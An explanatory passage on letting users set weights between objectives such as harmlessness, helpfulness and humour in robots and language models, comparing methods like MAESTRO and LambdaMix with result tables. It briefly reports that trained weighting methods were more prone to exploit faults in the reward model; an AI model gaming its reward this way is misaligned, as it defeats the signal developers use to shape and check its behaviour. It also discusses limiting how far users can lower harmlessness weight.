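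Most people can't say what weight they give to safety, so Hwang and colleagues tried to infer it for five scenarios, such as a robot working at night near a sleeping child. They compared the inferred weights with weights chosen by experts (a cosine similarity of 1 means the same proportions), and then asked people how often the resulting behaviour suited its scenario better than behaviour meant for another:

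| Source of the weights | Similarity to experts' weights | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| 25 comparisons of pairs of runs | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| A written instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 0.61 | 60.0% |

Comparing small groups of runs worked best, probably because a priority is easier to see in two runs with the same weights than in one. The written instruction satisfied people more often than its similarity score suggests. That score is hard to interpret, since a guess of equal weights would get 0.63 if the experts had split all the weight evenly between two of the five objectives. Guessing would satisfy people half the time, so even 65% leaves many mismatches.

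#### Language models with adjustable weights

The simplest way to give a language model the weights is to state them in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question and use the same weights to reward the answer. The model needs training to follow the weights. *MATO* (2026) reports that writing weights into the prompt of an untrained model gave poor control over helpfulness and humour. Trained methods gave smooth trade-off curves but were more prone to exploit faults in the reward model.

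Lee and colleagues found that results also depend on which objective weights are sampled during training. Sampling mostly balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it collapsed the trade-off curve, and sampling near the extremes restored it. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights where the policy currently gets the lowest reward. They report that it produced the best curve on most tasks after 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the GPU time needed to train a separate model for each weighting. The extra training may be wasted, however, if no policy could get a higher reward at those weights.

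Karouzos and Aletras put the weights into the network instead. Their method, LambdaMix, adds a small set of trainable parameters, an *adapter*, for each objective. The user's weights set the proportions in which the adapters combine, much as in Rewarded Soups, but the adapters train together in those mixtures. On a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, with eleven settings from all harmlessness to all helpfulness, the results were:

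| Measure | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness at equal weights | 5.59 | 5.38 |
| Harmlessness at equal weights | 8.49 | 8.16 |
| Span in helpfulness | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Span in harmlessness | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Reversals, both objectives | 1 | 5 |
| Hypervolume | 0.87 | 0.78 |

At equal weights, LambdaMix also beat a GDPO model trained for exactly that balance, which scored 5.04 and 7.75. But on another model, Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes each request among separately trained adapters covered a larger area than LambdaMix did. Learned reward models scored all of these answers, so people might not notice the same differences.

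The narrow spans in the right-hand column suggest that an instruction like "80% harmless" can leave a policy's behaviour almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues' results are more favourable to prompts, but the two teams used different training methods and sampled the weights differently, and neither tested the other's method. Developers should measure the span and reversals of such a control before offering it to users.

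If users can adjust the policy, the team also has to decide how far. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the prompt contains a question about making a bomb and a request for an answer that is 80% harmless. The same interface would accept 0%. Rame and colleagues favour personalisation within limits. A team could, for instance, require harmlessness to have at least half the weight, then test for harmful answers and needless refusals at both ends of the permitted range.
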